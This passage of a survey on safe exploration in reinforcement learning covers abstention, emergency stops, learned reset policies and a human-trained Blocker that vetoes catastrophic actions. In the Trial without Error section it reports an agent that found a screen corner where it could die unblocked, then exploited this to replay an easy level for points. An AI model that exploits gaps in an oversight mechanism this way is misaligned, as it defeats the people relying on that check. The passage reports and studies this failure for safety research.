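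Liaw and Plaut's earlier impossibility result concerned an agent that can abstain, but they also show when such an agent can learn without a mentor. Instead of abstaining, the agent can commit, which means following an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows one situation where the average reward for committing is positive, and $L$ again limits how fast rewards change with distance from that situation.

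Standard algorithms for such problems try every action at least once. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the expected distance from the familiar situation is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm therefore never experiments farther than $\ln T$ from the familiar situation, where $T$ is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this limit is 13.8 units. The algorithm divides the region within the limit into small cells and commits in each one until the data show that committing there is harmful.

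If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr(\|x\| \ge \ln T),$$

where the second term is the price of abstaining far from home. Never committing has a regret of at most $T$. For $n = 1$, ignoring constants, the first term drops below that only after about 25 million rounds.

This is not zero violation. SafeOpt tries a setting only after certifying it as safe, whereas this agent commits until it has evidence of harm. With $L = 1$, a single mistake inside the region can cause a loss of nearly 14 units.

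To avoid any expected loss, the agent would have to commit only where smoothness guarantees a reward of at least zero. If committing earns 0.5 in the familiar situation and $L$ is 0.1, the agent could commit only within 5 units of that situation. Abstaining must also be harmless at any moment, which is true for a parked robot but not for a car in the fast lane. An unnecessary abstention forgoes at most 1 unit of reward, but an agent that abstains too late has already suffered the loss.

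### An emergency stop

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a stop action that always returns it to its starting state, from any state. The paper's method, MASE, estimates the immediate safety cost of every action, with an error bar $\Gamma$ that holds for all states and actions with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent may take only actions whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. If it reaches a state with no such action, it uses the stop action before it violates the limit.

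With the stop, the robot does not need to know the dynamics in advance, such as which dry corridor leads to the flooded basement. It can enter the corridor, find that every next action would take it into the water, and return to its dock. MASE then has no violations during training, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The agent also learns to avoid needing the stop. The action that led to a stop gets a penalty of $c/\min_a\Gamma$, where $c$ is a constant and $\min_a\Gamma$ is the smallest error bar among the actions in the state where the agent stopped. If that error bar is 0.5, the penalty is $2c$, and if it is 0.01, the penalty is $100c$. Early stops are often false alarms, so the algorithm penalizes them less and revises old penalties as its estimates improve.

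On two Safety Gym tasks, with five random seeds each, MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, while CPO and a Lagrangian method repeatedly exceeded it. MASE's final policies earned less reward, probably because its cautious stops cut exploration short. Its error bars came from a learned model, and the tests do not show that those error bars were valid everywhere.

The main objection is that many systems have no such action. Wendl and colleagues call the assumption restrictive because it requires a stop that can effectively "stop time" in any state. A car 2 metres from a wall at 15 m/s will hit it even under full braking, and cutting a helicopter's engine in flight makes matters worse. SOOPER instead uses a fallback policy that takes time to work, so it has to predict what will happen in the meantime. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that stops can be too expensive in hazardous places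 if a person has to intervene.

For zero violation, the stop must work every time and take effect before the next harmful step, whereas a false alarm only reduces reward and wastes time. If the stop is delayed by half a second, a car at 10 m/s travels another 5 metres, so the agent would have to trigger the stop earlier, which again requires knowledge of the dynamics.

### Learning to undo

If nobody supplies a way to reset the system, an agent can try to learn one. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return the system to its starting state. Before each forward action, the agent estimates how likely the reset policy is to succeed afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over at once. If the reset policy fails too often, a person has to restore the system.

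The experiments, all in simulation, needed fewer manual resets but still needed some. A robot arm that could knock a puck out of reach needed half as many as with ordinary training. A running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many and also earned more reward. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold for switching cut manual resets by 78%.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. For zero violation, its estimates would have to be right from the first step, which means it would already have to know a safe way back. If the agent switches to resetting too late, it will already have gone over the cliff, but if it switches too early, it may never explore, as happened in the grid world when the rule for switching was very cautious.

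Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train an agent to recognise irreversible states and call for help when it enters one. People therefore don't have to watch it constantly, but it calls for help only after it has made the mistake.

### A person who blocks actions

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and permanently replaced the person.

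In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* it was shooting one's own defences. The agent caused no catastrophes in either game. In *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, blocking reduced deaths from 5,000 to 100 per million frames. An earlier version of the Blocker had worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could die in the top right corner of the screen without being stopped. Dying let the agent replay an easy level for more points, so training rewarded it for finding deaths that the Blocker failed to prevent.

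The Blocker also has to stay in place. Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the danger, and its probability of choosing a catastrophic action sometimes rose to 0.3 even after it had mastered the game.

Human time limits the method. The hours needed are the time per decision, times the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For *Pong* this was

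$$0.8\ \text{seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}.$$

An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 frames, so a person would have to watch continuously for 111 days to collect the same 120 examples. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take at least a year for *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from.

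A blocker has a harder job than a mentor because, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, a mentor only has to know a safe action, while a blocker has to recognise every catastrophic one. Zero violation requires both the person and the network to catch every catastrophic action, even in states no one has seen. If they block a harmless action, the agent only loses some reward.

The block must also come while a safe action still exists. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the player could avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in *Pong* is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle. A supervisor who steps in when the danger becomes obvious may have no safe action left.
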